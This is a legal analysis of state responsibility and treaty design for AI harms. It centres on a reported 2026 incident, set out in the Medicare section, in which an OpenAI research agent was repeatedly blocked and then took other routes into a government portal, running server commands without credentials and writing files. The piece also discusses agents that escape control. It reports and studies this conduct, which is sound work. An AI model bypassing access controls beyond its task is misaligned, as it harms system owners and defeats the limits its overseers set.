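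Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* warns that governments seeking consensus on an AI treaty might weaken existing legal standards. If the parties agreed to test only models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, a government could cite the agreement as evidence that nobody considered it reasonable to test smaller ones. Negotiators could undermine that argument by stating that the threshold is a minimum and that parties must still act on any serious danger they discover in models below it.

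## Breach, attribution and remedies under an AI treaty

When a state neglects its duty to prevent AI harm, or breaks a more precise treaty rule, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility determine the legal consequences. Under Article 2, actions and omissions can both be wrongful. Article 3 makes international law the only standard for whether conduct is wrongful, so domestic law does not settle the question. The articles set no general requirement of intent or negligence, and whether fault matters depends on the obligation at issue.

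An AI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful test of these rules because its facts are fairly well known and no government appears to have ordered it.

### The intrusion into the Medicare portal

On 18 June, researchers at OpenAI were using an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), after repeated blocks the model tried other routes and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an Information Age timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data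 from another health agency.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend", and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor".

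The Australian government also complained about the delay. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the intrusion to its discovery, which OpenAI dates to 11 August. The company took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, and did so by emailing a public mailbox that staff did not check until the following afternoon.

### Attribution to the United States

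International law does not treat a company's conduct as that of its home state merely because the state could have regulated it. To attribute the intrusion itself to the United States, Australia would need to show a closer link between the US government and OpenAI.

Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. OpenAI is a private company, so it is not covered. Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison, but only when they act in that capacity. Looking up another country's medicine spending in an internal test is not an exercise of governmental authority, even if OpenAI also sells services to the US government.

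Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The ICJ set a high standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. Australia could not meet either test without evidence that American officials had taken part in the work.

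Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. In *Tehran Hostages* (1980), the ICJ did not find that the militants were acting for Iran when they seized the American embassy. But Ayatollah Khomeini then approved the occupation and declared that it would continue until the United States handed over the former shah, and the Court held that these statements made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Publicly defending OpenAI would fall well short of adoption. The United States might come closer if an American agency took the Australian files, knowing how OpenAI had got them, and endorsed the operation as its own.

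On the known facts, then, the intrusion is not attributable to the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* says the model acted "of its own volition". That may capture what alarmed people about the incident, but it doesn't create a new kind of legal actor, and the legal question is still whether a state was behind the agent.

Besides establishing attribution, Australia would have to show that the intrusion broke a rule of international law. The ban on intervention requires coercion, and the intrusion did not coerce Australia into any decision. It did not resemble a use of force either, so Australia would have to argue that it violated Australian sovereignty. France has said since 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems can violate its sovereignty, but the United Kingdom has denied since 2018 that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. No general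 treaty prohibits peacetime espionage, so an American agency that read the same files might not have broken any rule that both Australia and the United States accept.

### Responsibility for failing to prevent the intrusion

Australia could instead base its claim on the American government's failure to regulate OpenAI. The ICJ explained in its 2025 opinion on climate change that when a state fails to exercise due diligence in regulating private emitters, the wrongful act is the state's own omission. A claimant therefore does not have to attribute the companies' emissions to the state. By the same reasoning, Australia would not have to show that OpenAI acted for the United States.

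Australia would then have to show that the intrusion infringed one of its rights or caused it significant harm. Both are doubtful, because the portal held non-sensitive statistics and the rule on sovereignty is disputed. The case would be easier if the model had deleted records or interrupted payments to patients.

Proving that the US government knew of the intrusion is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI did not discover it until August, and there is no sign that the government knew of it while it was happening. Australia might argue that the government should have known that internal agents posed this kind of risk. But OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only made headlines in July, after the Medicare intrusion. According to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*, agents also got into sites belonging to the US Commerce Department and the Securities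 and Exchange Commission. Once American officials learned of those intrusions, they had good reason to expect similar ones abroad. A claim over a new intrusion in December 2026 would therefore be much stronger than a claim over the one in June.

Australia would also have to identify a reasonable measure that the United States had failed to take, such as requiring developers to isolate experimental agents from the internet. The US government plainly has the capacity to impose such a rule, but it is much less certain that the customary duty required it to do so in June.

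The notification delay could support a separate complaint if the US government had known about the intrusion in August and did not give warning. That would resemble *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania failed to warn ships about mines that it must have known were there. OpenAI's silence alone would not support such a complaint, because the customary duty to warn binds states.

### A treaty duty to supervise developers

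Suppose the United States and Australia had been parties to an AI treaty with this clause: "Each Party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction do not connect experimental agents to the internet without its approval, and shall notify any affected Party of unauthorised access within 72 hours of the developer discovering it."

If the United States had no approval system on 18 June, it would have breached the clause even if it knew nothing about this particular agent. The harm to Australia would affect the amount of compensation, but not whether there was a breach. If the United States had a serious system and OpenAI had evaded it, the result would be less clear. The Seabed Disputes Chamber held in 2011 that a duty to "ensure" compliance by private operators is an obligation of conduct, so a state that has adopted suitable rules and enforced them diligently may have a defence.

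A breach of the notification deadline would be harder to dispute. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, so the deadline would have expired on 14 August, almost four weeks before the email. The United States could object that it cannot pass on what a company hides from it. Negotiators could prevent that objection by requiring each government to make developers report to it immediately.

Australia is already planning such a rule in its own law. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported in November that the government will require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, and to open the models for evaluation. Such a law can bind companies within Australia's jurisdiction, but it does not oblige the United States to supervise them.

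A treaty could go further and attribute private conduct to the state directly. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each party internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private entities. The 1972 convention on liability for space objects requires the launching state to pay for damage on the ground even without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under that convention and general principles. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million to settle the claim, without admitting liability.

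Countries with many AI developers would resist such a clause because it would make them responsible for every serious mistake by a private laboratory. It would also be harder to apply than the space rules. A few states launch satellites from known sites, whereas a company may train a model in one country, run it in another and sell it to customers everywhere. The treaty would have to specify which of those countries is responsible.

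### When a state deploys the agent

If an American intelligence agency had deployed the same agent, Article 4 would attribute the decision to deploy it to the United States, because the agency is a state organ. This would be true even if nobody had told the agent to bypass the portal's blocks. Similarly, a state that fires a missile is still acting when the missile's guidance system fails, although the failure may affect whether the state has breached the relevant rule.

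Article 7 similarly attributes the conduct of an organ, or of a person or entity with governmental authority, to the state even when they exceed their powers or disobey instructions. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is similar in practice, but the article concerns officials and institutions, and calling software an "organ" or an "entity" stretches those terms somewhat.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that courts should interpret the Commission's articles in an evolving way, so that the acts of an AI agent deployed by a state count as the state's acts. It rejects legal personhood for the agents as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. That is the better choice, because personhood could let a state blame the machine. But existing law may be adequate for an ordinary break-in if lawyers treat the agent as equipment and focus on the state agency that used it. The proposal would add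 more for agents that run for months, choose their own tasks and instruct other systems, because each of their acts is harder to trace to a human decision.

The central proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* is that states deploy agents that follow their instructions except where an action would violate a designated treaty. If that treaty prohibited entry into another party's non-public systems, the agent should stop when the portal refused it access. The agent might still misread the treaty, and the state would remain responsible for the resulting breach, as it would for a government lawyer's mistake. The proposal does not cover agents deployed by private actors, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's model in June.

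Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, adds that a state can be responsible before it uses a system. Under her "compliance-by-design" approach, a state must ensure during development or procurement that its AI complies with the state's international obligations. An agency that bought an AI agent known to bypass access controls, and installed no safeguard, would therefore have failed in this duty before the break-in.

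Human approval of an AI system's recommendation may mean little in practice. Boutin describes how an official with the formal power to reject the recommendation may have no real ability to evaluate it, and so tends to follow it. Blaming that official personally may be unfair, but the state chose the system and the procedure, so its responsibility need not depend on finding one culpable person. Boutin writes about military AI but considers many of her arguments relevant to other state uses.

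The next table compares these versions of the Medicare incident.

| Version | Conduct at issue | What Australia would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI acts alone; no AI treaty | The US government's failure to prevent the intrusion | An infringement or significant harm, knowledge, and a reasonable measure that the government neglected | The claim probably fails |
| OpenAI acts alone; treaty duty to supervise | The government's failure to approve tests or give notice | No adequate approval system, or no notice within 72 hours | Breach is likely |
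| OpenAI acts alone; treaty attributes private conduct to the state | The intrusion itself | That the intrusion violated an obligation of the United States | Depends on the rule about intrusions |
| A US agency deploys the agent | The agency's operation | The agency's involvement and the same violation | Attribution is clear; breach is disputed without a specific ban |

### Excuses

Even if Australia proved a breach, the United States could invoke one of the circumstances in Articles 20 to 26 that make otherwise wrongful conduct lawful, such as consent. Australia had consented to ordinary requests by offering statistics for download on a public portal, but the blocks showed that this consent did not extend to the server's internal files.

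A state that has lost control of an AI system might invoke force majeure under Article 23, which covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. The state cannot invoke it if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. A government that knows its AI agents sometimes ignore restrictions, and still connects them to the internet, has accepted much of the risk. The defence would be more plausible if an earthquake destroyed the safety systems of a monitored data centre.

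Under Article 25, necessity excuses a breach only if the breach is the sole means of protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach also must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community. Hungary relied on necessity in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) after abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia because of fears about drinking water and the environment. The ICJ accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found that the dangers were too uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had other ways to respond.

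A party to an AI treaty might claim that it had to carry out a prohibited training run to build a defence against somebody else's dangerous model. It would have to show that existing models, shutting down data centres or help from other parties could not meet the danger, and that the new model didn't expose everyone else to an equally serious risk. A court would be right to treat this plea sceptically, because nearly any competitor could make the same claim. Even if the plea succeeded, the party might still owe compensation for material loss, a question Article 27 leaves open.

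### Stopping the breach and repairing the damage

A responsible state must end the breach and make full reparation. If circumstances require, it must also offer assurances that the breach will not happen again (Article 30). As Boutin notes, these consequences arise whether or not another state makes a claim.

If the United States were responsible for the Medicare intrusion, it might still have to ensure that any copied files were deleted, even though the intrusion ended before anyone noticed it. This would be a form of restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation as far as possible. Compensation covers financial loss that restitution does not repair. Satisfaction, such as a formal apology, addresses injury that cannot properly be measured in money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company had not done enough, but this would not count as satisfaction, which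 has to come from the responsible state.

Australia's main loss was probably the cost of the investigation. In 2018, the ICJ ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for unlawful activities in a wetland, more than half of it for expenses such as monitoring the site. A court could likewise award the reasonable cost of a forensic examination. Under Article 39, it would consider any negligence by Australia that contributed to the injury. The United States might point out that the portal was a legacy system, although weak security does not authorise an intrusion.

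Causation is harder to prove when the breach is a failure to prevent something. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide because it was not sufficiently certain that proper efforts would have stopped the killing. If the United States had failed to operate an approval system, Australia would therefore have to show that such a system would probably have blocked this agent. A treaty could reverse that burden, or set a fixed payment for each failure to report.

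### Who may complain

As the injured state, Australia could normally bring the claim. The local remedies rule from the *ELSI* case would not require it to sue OpenAI in California first, because the claim would be for an injury to the state itself. But an Australian company with damaged servers might have to try the American courts before its government could take up its case.

More states could complain about a breach of a global limit on AI training. Article 42 treats every party as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, since each party's restraint depends on restraint by the rest. The training limit in the MIRI draft works the same way. If the United States secretly trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, Brazil could complain without showing that the model had harmed anyone in Brazil.

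Under Article 48, states that are not specially injured can also act when an obligation protects a collective interest of a group they belong to, or is owed to the whole international community. They can demand an end to the breach and reparation for the victims. But Article 48 does not give any court jurisdiction over their claims. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. A court could hear a claim against either state only if a treaty clause gave it jurisdiction or that state consented to the particular case.

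### Countermeasures

An injured state that cannot take its claim to a court can take countermeasures, which Articles 49 to 54 restrict closely. It may temporarily stop performing some of its own obligations towards the responsible state to induce that state to comply. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply, and normally must also announce the measure and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach a peremptory norm.

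The *Air Services* arbitration (1978) arose after France refused to let the American airline Pan Am change to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. In response, the United States prepared to bar certain French flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted that the United States could take such measures and did not find them clearly disproportionate.

If the United States were responsible for the Medicare intrusion, Australia might suspend a minor trade commitment until Washington offered an assurance or compensation. Even if the United States were not responsible, Australia could stop buying OpenAI's products, unless a treaty required it to buy them. Lawyers call this kind of unfriendly but lawful response retorsion. Breaking into OpenAI's servers would be much riskier for Australia. If the United States turned out not to be responsible, the break-in could not qualify as a countermeasure,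 and Australia might be the only state to have committed an internationally wrongful act.

These conditions would severely limit responses to a breach of the MIRI draft. China could not justify its own prohibited training run as a countermeasure against an American one, because nobody can reliably reverse such a run once others have copied the model, and because China would also be breaking its promise to parties that had done nothing wrong. However, if a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows any of them to suspend the treaty with respect to itself. Such suspensions could lawfully restart the race the treaty was meant to stop, so the parties would have good reason to agree on stronger intermediate sanctions.

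### Treaties with their own remedies

A treaty can replace some of these rules with its own procedures. *Tehran Hostages*, which called diplomatic law a "self-contained regime", is often cited for a very broad version of this idea. Iran had answered the American claim by pointing to decades of alleged American interference, including the 1953 coup. The Court did not accept this as a justification because diplomatic law had its own remedies for abuse by diplomats.

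But the Court still applied the general law of state responsibility. It used ordinary attribution rules to connect the militants to Iran, ordered Iran to release the hostages and held that Iran owed reparation. Diplomatic law ruled out only retaliation against protected people.

The World Trade Organization goes further towards replacing countermeasures. Its rules explicitly require members to seek redress for violations of its agreements through its procedures, bar them from deciding on their own that another member has broken those agreements, and require authorisation before they retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The system originally offered panels and an appeal that no single government could block. Since late 2019, however, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals because the United States blocked appointments, so a government that loses before a panel can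 file an appeal that the body cannot decide.

Under the Commission's 2006 conclusions on fragmentation, general law can apply again if a special regime fails. Signs of failure include institutions that don't perform their task, persistent non-compliance, and the withdrawal of parties that the regime depends on. It is hard to say when a deadlock becomes a failure. If a state could declare failure after one unwelcome decision, it could escape almost any agreed procedure.

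In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ held that the general rules on state responsibility apply to breaches of the climate treaties. Some states had argued that the treaties displaced those rules, relying on the Paris Agreement's provision on loss and damage and on its compliance committee. The Court rejected this argument even though states had recorded, when they adopted the Agreement, that the loss and damage provision "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

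Its reasoning fits the wording, since a provision that supplies no basis for compensation leaves other bases in place. The compliance committee is meant to help governments in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, so its role differs from that of a court deciding on reparation. Several Pacific island states had also declared, on joining the Agreement, that they were not giving up any rights under the law of state responsibility. Negotiators who want an AI treaty to exclude compensation will need much more direct language than the Paris compromise.

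### Disputes and withdrawal under the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft sends disputes to the Executive Council, and parties that break the agreement may face sanctions. The Council is stronger than the Paris Agreement's compliance committee because it is supposed to decide who is right and respond to non-compliance. But its members are governments, and the United States or China could block a decision against itself, which makes the Council weaker than a court.

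Scher and colleagues defend a small Council because fewer governments would have to agree before it could change the rules. They also think the agreement has to accommodate the strategic interests of the United States and China. These practical reasons for giving the two countries control are poor grounds for assuming that every other party has surrendered its legal remedies to them.

Under the approach the ICJ took in 2025, the ordinary duties to stop a breach and repair the damage would apply alongside the Council's power to decide disputes, unless the final text expressly removed those duties. A member injured by a prohibited model could therefore claim compensation, even if the Council had imposed only export restrictions. Parties may have to bring the complaint to the Council before looking for another forum, and the agreement would not give them a court.

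Countermeasures raise a harder question. The parties presumably created a collective procedure to gain some control over retaliation, and a member that immediately imposed its own measures would undermine that procedure. In this respect, the MIRI draft resembles diplomatic law and the WTO more than the Paris Agreement. The best reading is that members must use Article XI before taking countermeasures and keep following it while it has a reasonable chance of working.

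If the accused party blocked the Council, the argument for exclusivity would be much weaker. Article 52 of the Commission's articles bars countermeasures while a dispute is pending before a court or tribunal with power to bind the parties, provided the breach has stopped. According to the commentary, "court or tribunal" does not include political organs such as the Security Council, and the Executive Council would be closer to the Security Council than to a court. An injured member could then take proportionate, non-forcible countermeasures. A powerful member could abuse that right by causing the deadlock and then claiming the freedom to retaliate, so the right should be available only to a state that has used the procedure in good faith.

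Sanctions that the parties have accepted in advance are based on consent, so they need not meet every condition for countermeasures. A member that agreed to export restrictions as the penalty for a breach cannot complain that they violate its rights under the same agreement. But its consent covers only the sanctions in the text. If the draft allowed visa bans and export controls, it would be hard to read it as also allowing other members to seize a central bank's reserves.

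Withdrawal under Article XV does not cancel a state's responsibility for earlier breaches. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty relationship does not affect rights and obligations already created under the treaty, unless the parties agree otherwise. If a member carries out a prohibited run in March and gives notice of withdrawal in April, it remains bound during the twelve-month notice period and still owes reparation for the March run after it leaves.

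A run that begins after withdrawal does not breach the training limit, because the limit no longer binds the state. The remaining members could refuse to sell it chips unless another treaty required them to sell. They could take countermeasures over the earlier breach if it remained unrepaired, but not over the new run unless it violated customary international law or another obligation.

The draft would be clearer if it stated that Article XI still applies, after a state withdraws, to disputes about its earlier conduct. Otherwise a state might leave while the Council was considering its case and argue that the procedure no longer applied. The remaining members could reply that the duty to settle the dispute had already arisen, but they should not have to rely on that argument.

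### Claims by states outside the agreement

A state that is not party to the treaty has no duty to use the Executive Council, since it never agreed to Article XI. If an AI agent developed in a member state shut down a hospital in a non-party's territory, the non-party could rely on the customary duty of prevention. A finding by the Council that the developer had complied with the agreement might be evidence of reasonable care, but it would not bind the non-party.

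The non-party could also challenge sanctions that violated an earlier treaty, or an unlawful attack on one of its data centres. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another state commit an act that would be wrongful for both. A member that supplied the data centre's coordinates, knowing that another member would bomb it unlawfully, could therefore share responsibility, and the non-party might have a claim against both. An agreement under which intelligence agencies cooperate to find hidden chips could expose members to such claims.

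A state outside the treaty would have no treaty right to demand compliance with the training limit unless the members had intended to give it one. If the United States exceeded the limit of 10^24 FLOP without causing harm, Australia, as a non-party, could not base a claim on that breach alone. It would have to show that the United States had breached another obligation, such as the customary duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

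Most non-parties would also struggle to find a court that could hear a case against the United States or China. The treaty's members could create a claims commission open to any injured state. In 1981, after the Tehran hostage crisis, Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in The Hague that has decided thousands of claims, although the two governments had no diplomatic relations. The commission could let non-parties accept its jurisdiction for a particular incident without joining the rest of the treaty.

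## Whether vague AI safety commitments bind states and change existing law

A state owes reparation only if it has breached an obligation, and many government statements about AI may not have created one. If the United States missed a session of its AI dialogue with China, China would have a legal complaint only if the two governments had bound themselves to meet. If they had bound themselves in terms as vague as the human-control clause, a court would have to decide what those terms require before it could find a breach. Whether such a clause would alter the duties both countries already owe under customary law is a separate question.

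### How courts identify a binding agreement

Governments often publish communiqués that look like agreements. The ICJ decides whether such a text is a treaty by looking for an intention to create legal rights and duties, which it infers mainly from the wording and the circumstances. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), Greece tried to sue Turkey on the basis of a press communiqué that their prime ministers had issued in Brussels in 1975. The communiqué, which nobody had signed or initialled, recorded their decision that the Court should resolve a seabed dispute. The Court held that an unsigned communiqué can be a binding agreement, but that this one did not allow Greece to sue alone, because Turkey had consistently expected the two governments to negotiate a joint submission first.

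The Court reached the opposite result in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), which concerned meeting minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed in Doha. Bahrain's minister said he had meant only to record a political understanding. The Court said it didn't need to consider his intentions, because he had signed a text listing commitments his government had accepted.

A government can therefore bind itself without meaning to. But signing a text that uses strong verbs may not be enough to create a binding commitment. In 2002, China and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a declaration in which they "undertake" to exercise self-restraint in the South China Sea. The tribunal in the *South China Sea* arbitration treated it as a political document, partly because the same governments had tried and failed to agree on a binding code.

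*Bolivia v. Chile* (2018) shows that many friendly statements may not add up to a legal obligation. Bolivia argued that decades of declarations and diplomatic notes obliged Chile to negotiate over Bolivian access to the Pacific. The Court examined them one by one and found that they expressed only a willingness to negotiate. It added that considering them together made no difference, since none of them had created an obligation on its own.

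### Promises by a single government

A state can also bind itself by a public promise that no other state has accepted. Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The French president and several ministers then said publicly that France would end these tests after its 1974 series. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the ICJ held that these statements bound France, although nobody had offered anything in return.

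The Court also said that judges should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. For example, when France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to hold Mali to its president's remark in a press interview that the country would accept a mediation commission's decision on its border with Burkina Faso. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), France had been addressing the whole world and had no obvious treaty partner, whereas Mali and Burkina Faso could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. The United States and China could also make an ordinary agreement if they wanted to be bound on AI safety.

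### The Delhi declaration

The declaration that governments endorsed in Delhi in February 2026 clearly does not bind them. The official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States and China, along with the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. They "take note" of several initiatives and "recognize" others, and the text repeatedly describes these initiatives as voluntary or non-binding.

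Strictly, the labels apply to the initiatives, such as a shared collection of safety tools called the Trusted AI Commons. No sentence calls the declaration itself non-binding. But a lawyer looking for a duty would have to rely on phrases like "we remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", which are too indefinite to be the kind of commitment that Qatar proved. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) also reports that the declaration contains no concrete commitments.

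Press accounts of such texts can be misleading. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reported that negotiators overcame American resistance at the end of the summit by adding a clause making the guidelines voluntary. But the draft dated 10 February, circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contains the words "voluntary and non-binding". Expreso also reported that the declaration demands human supervision of critical decisions in areas such as justice and health, but the final text contains no such requirement.

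A more specific text followed in September, on the margins of the UN General Assembly. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU initially signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The United States and China did not sign. The signatories want mandatory testing with outside review, reporting of serious incidents between governments, and a UN body that might verify compliance. These proposals would make good treaty provisions, but calling for them is evidence that the signatories don't think such rules exist yet.

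### The American and Chinese statements of 2026

The results of the September summit in Washington look more like an agreement. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states in its seventh item that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI dialogue and also agree to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same content.

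The best argument that these statements are binding is that two presidents approved specific steps and both governments published them. A treaty can consist of two related documents, and "agree to establish" is firmer than anything in the Delhi declaration. One of the steps, the next exchange, was set for November.

The circumstances suggest the opposite. Each government wrote its own account for the public, and there is no sign of a signed common text. The accounts use different names for the dialogue, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". China's list also includes matters that no state would litigate, such as a welcome for two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. It records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication, but it includes no further document on AI.

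Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune. Afterwards he told reporters he was "not looking to open it up" to China, CBS News reported. These remarks are about American AI policy in general, so they are weaker evidence about the channel. But they make it harder to argue that he meant to accept legal limits.

The September statements are therefore probably political rather than legally binding. Even if a court disagreed, they would oblige the two governments only to set up a channel and hold a meeting. The Tribune points out that the governments have no shared definition of an AI incident, so a government that kept quiet about an escaped model would not have broken any promise to report it.

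The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November has more substance but no text. An unwritten commitment can still bind a state. In *Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to its foreign minister's oral assurance that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. The minister had given the assurance directly to a Danish diplomat, in response to a request, on a matter within his responsibilities. Bessent, by contrast, was a treasury secretary telling a television channel about a conversation between two other people, and he gave different versions of what they had agreed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

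A president can bind his country, but Trump's statement on 20 November was less definite than the French promise to stop nuclear testing. He announced only a plan to agree on something, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

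### Whether a state can breach a vague duty

The human-control clause would pass this first test if it appeared in a ratified treaty, because the parties "shall take appropriate measures". But it can still look too vague to enforce. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht argued in *Norwegian Loans* (1957) that a state has accepted no legal obligation if it alone decides whether the obligation exists. If "appropriate" meant whatever each government considered appropriate, his objection would apply to much of the clause.

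Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the ICJ understood this to mean that they must apply the treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be realised. Good faith creates no obligation where none exists, but it limits how a state may use the discretion that a treaty leaves it.

Courts have enforced that limit even where treaties gave states more freedom than the human-control clause does. A treaty with Djibouti let France refuse legal assistance if it considered that a request would harm its security or other essential interests. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the ICJ examined whether France had refused in good faith. It accepted the refusal but found that France had breached a separate duty to give reasons.

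*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) is closer to how a court would treat an AI clause. The international whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on conditions they think fit. Japan argued that it had wide discretion over its research programme, but the Court asked whether the programme's design and methods were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and found that they were not. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme, with little scientific output. A court could similarly ask whether a government's AI measures were reasonably connected to human control, without deciding which measures would have been best.

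### The friendship clause and the climate pledges

Some treaty language is so general that it imposes no separate duty. The first article of the 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States provides that there "shall be firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between them. Iran argued that American attacks on its oil platforms had violated this article. In its 1996 judgment on jurisdiction in *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ held that the article did not import the whole law on peaceful relations into the treaty, and that Iran could not base its case on the article alone. But the Court said the article set an objective that should guide the interpretation of the treaty's other articles, and allowed the case to continue under the clause on freedom of commerce.

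The human-control clause could also fail to bind states if negotiators put it in a preamble or wrote that "AI shall remain under human control". The version discussed here requires the parties to take measures, and a court can examine whether they took any.

The ICJ's 2025 opinion on climate change shows that a court can read substantial obligations into language that leaves the choice of measures to states. Under Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement, each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. The Agreement does not specify how large the emissions cuts must be, and the large emitters argued that each country could decide this for itself.

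The Court disagreed. It relied on the Agreement's next paragraph, under which each pledge "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". The Court read "will" as a requirement, so pledges must become more demanding over time. Together they must also be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each government must do its utmost to make its own pledge an adequate contribution, and then make its best efforts to carry the pledge out. McMenamin sees this as the result the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani had argued for, in which surrounding principles restrain a state's subjective choice. According to Burri, the Chinese judge Xue Hanqin objected to the consequences for China.

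The Paris Agreement gave the Court far more guidance than the human-control clause would. The agreement sets a collective temperature goal, against which scientists can compare the pledges, and it refers explicitly to ambition. A court interpreting a sentence on AI without such detail would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "control" and the general duty of due diligence. It could identify a minimum standard, but it would have little basis for requiring measures to become stricter each year.

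Later decisions by the parties could supply what the clause lacks. The Paris Agreement sets the aim of holding warming "well below" 2°C while pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C. At meetings in 2021 and 2023, the parties resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The ICJ treated these decisions as an agreement on how to interpret the treaty and concluded that 1.5°C had become the goal. Burri doubts that the parties had really agreed, because the decisions used hortatory language and China, Russia and the United Kingdom described the goal less strictly in their submissions. If a conference of AI treaty parties resolved by consensus that "control" includes the ability to shut a system down, a court might rely on that decision even if some governments had thought it harmless.

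### What would breach the human-control clause

The table shows how the clause applies without any such later decision, if the system involved counts as "advanced AI". A party could also dispute that classification.

| Conduct of a party | Breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For several years it passes no law, issues no guidance and makes no agency responsible | Yes | It has taken no measures |
| It deploys an agent that it knows nobody can stop | Yes | It has itself given up control |
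| It learns that a company has lost control of an agent, could have the servers shut down, and does nothing | Yes | Inaction is not a reasonable choice of measure |
| It creates a safety regulator but gives it no staff or powers | Yes, in most circumstances | The measure has no reasonable connection to its stated aim |
| It refuses to limit the size of training runs | No | The clause contains no limit on size |
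| An agent escapes although the government enforced serious rules and reacted promptly | No | The clause requires measures, not success |
| It lets chatbots answer questions without a person approving each answer | No | Such a strict reading would ban ordinary products that the parties plainly accept |
| It relies entirely on voluntary promises by companies | Doubtful | This may be appropriate at first, but less so after repeated incidents |
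| It allows developers to publish model weights, the files anyone needs to run a copy | Doubtful | Each user can stop one copy, but nobody can stop them all |
| Its army uses a system that selects targets while an officer has a few seconds to cancel | Doubtful | The officer's control may be only formal |

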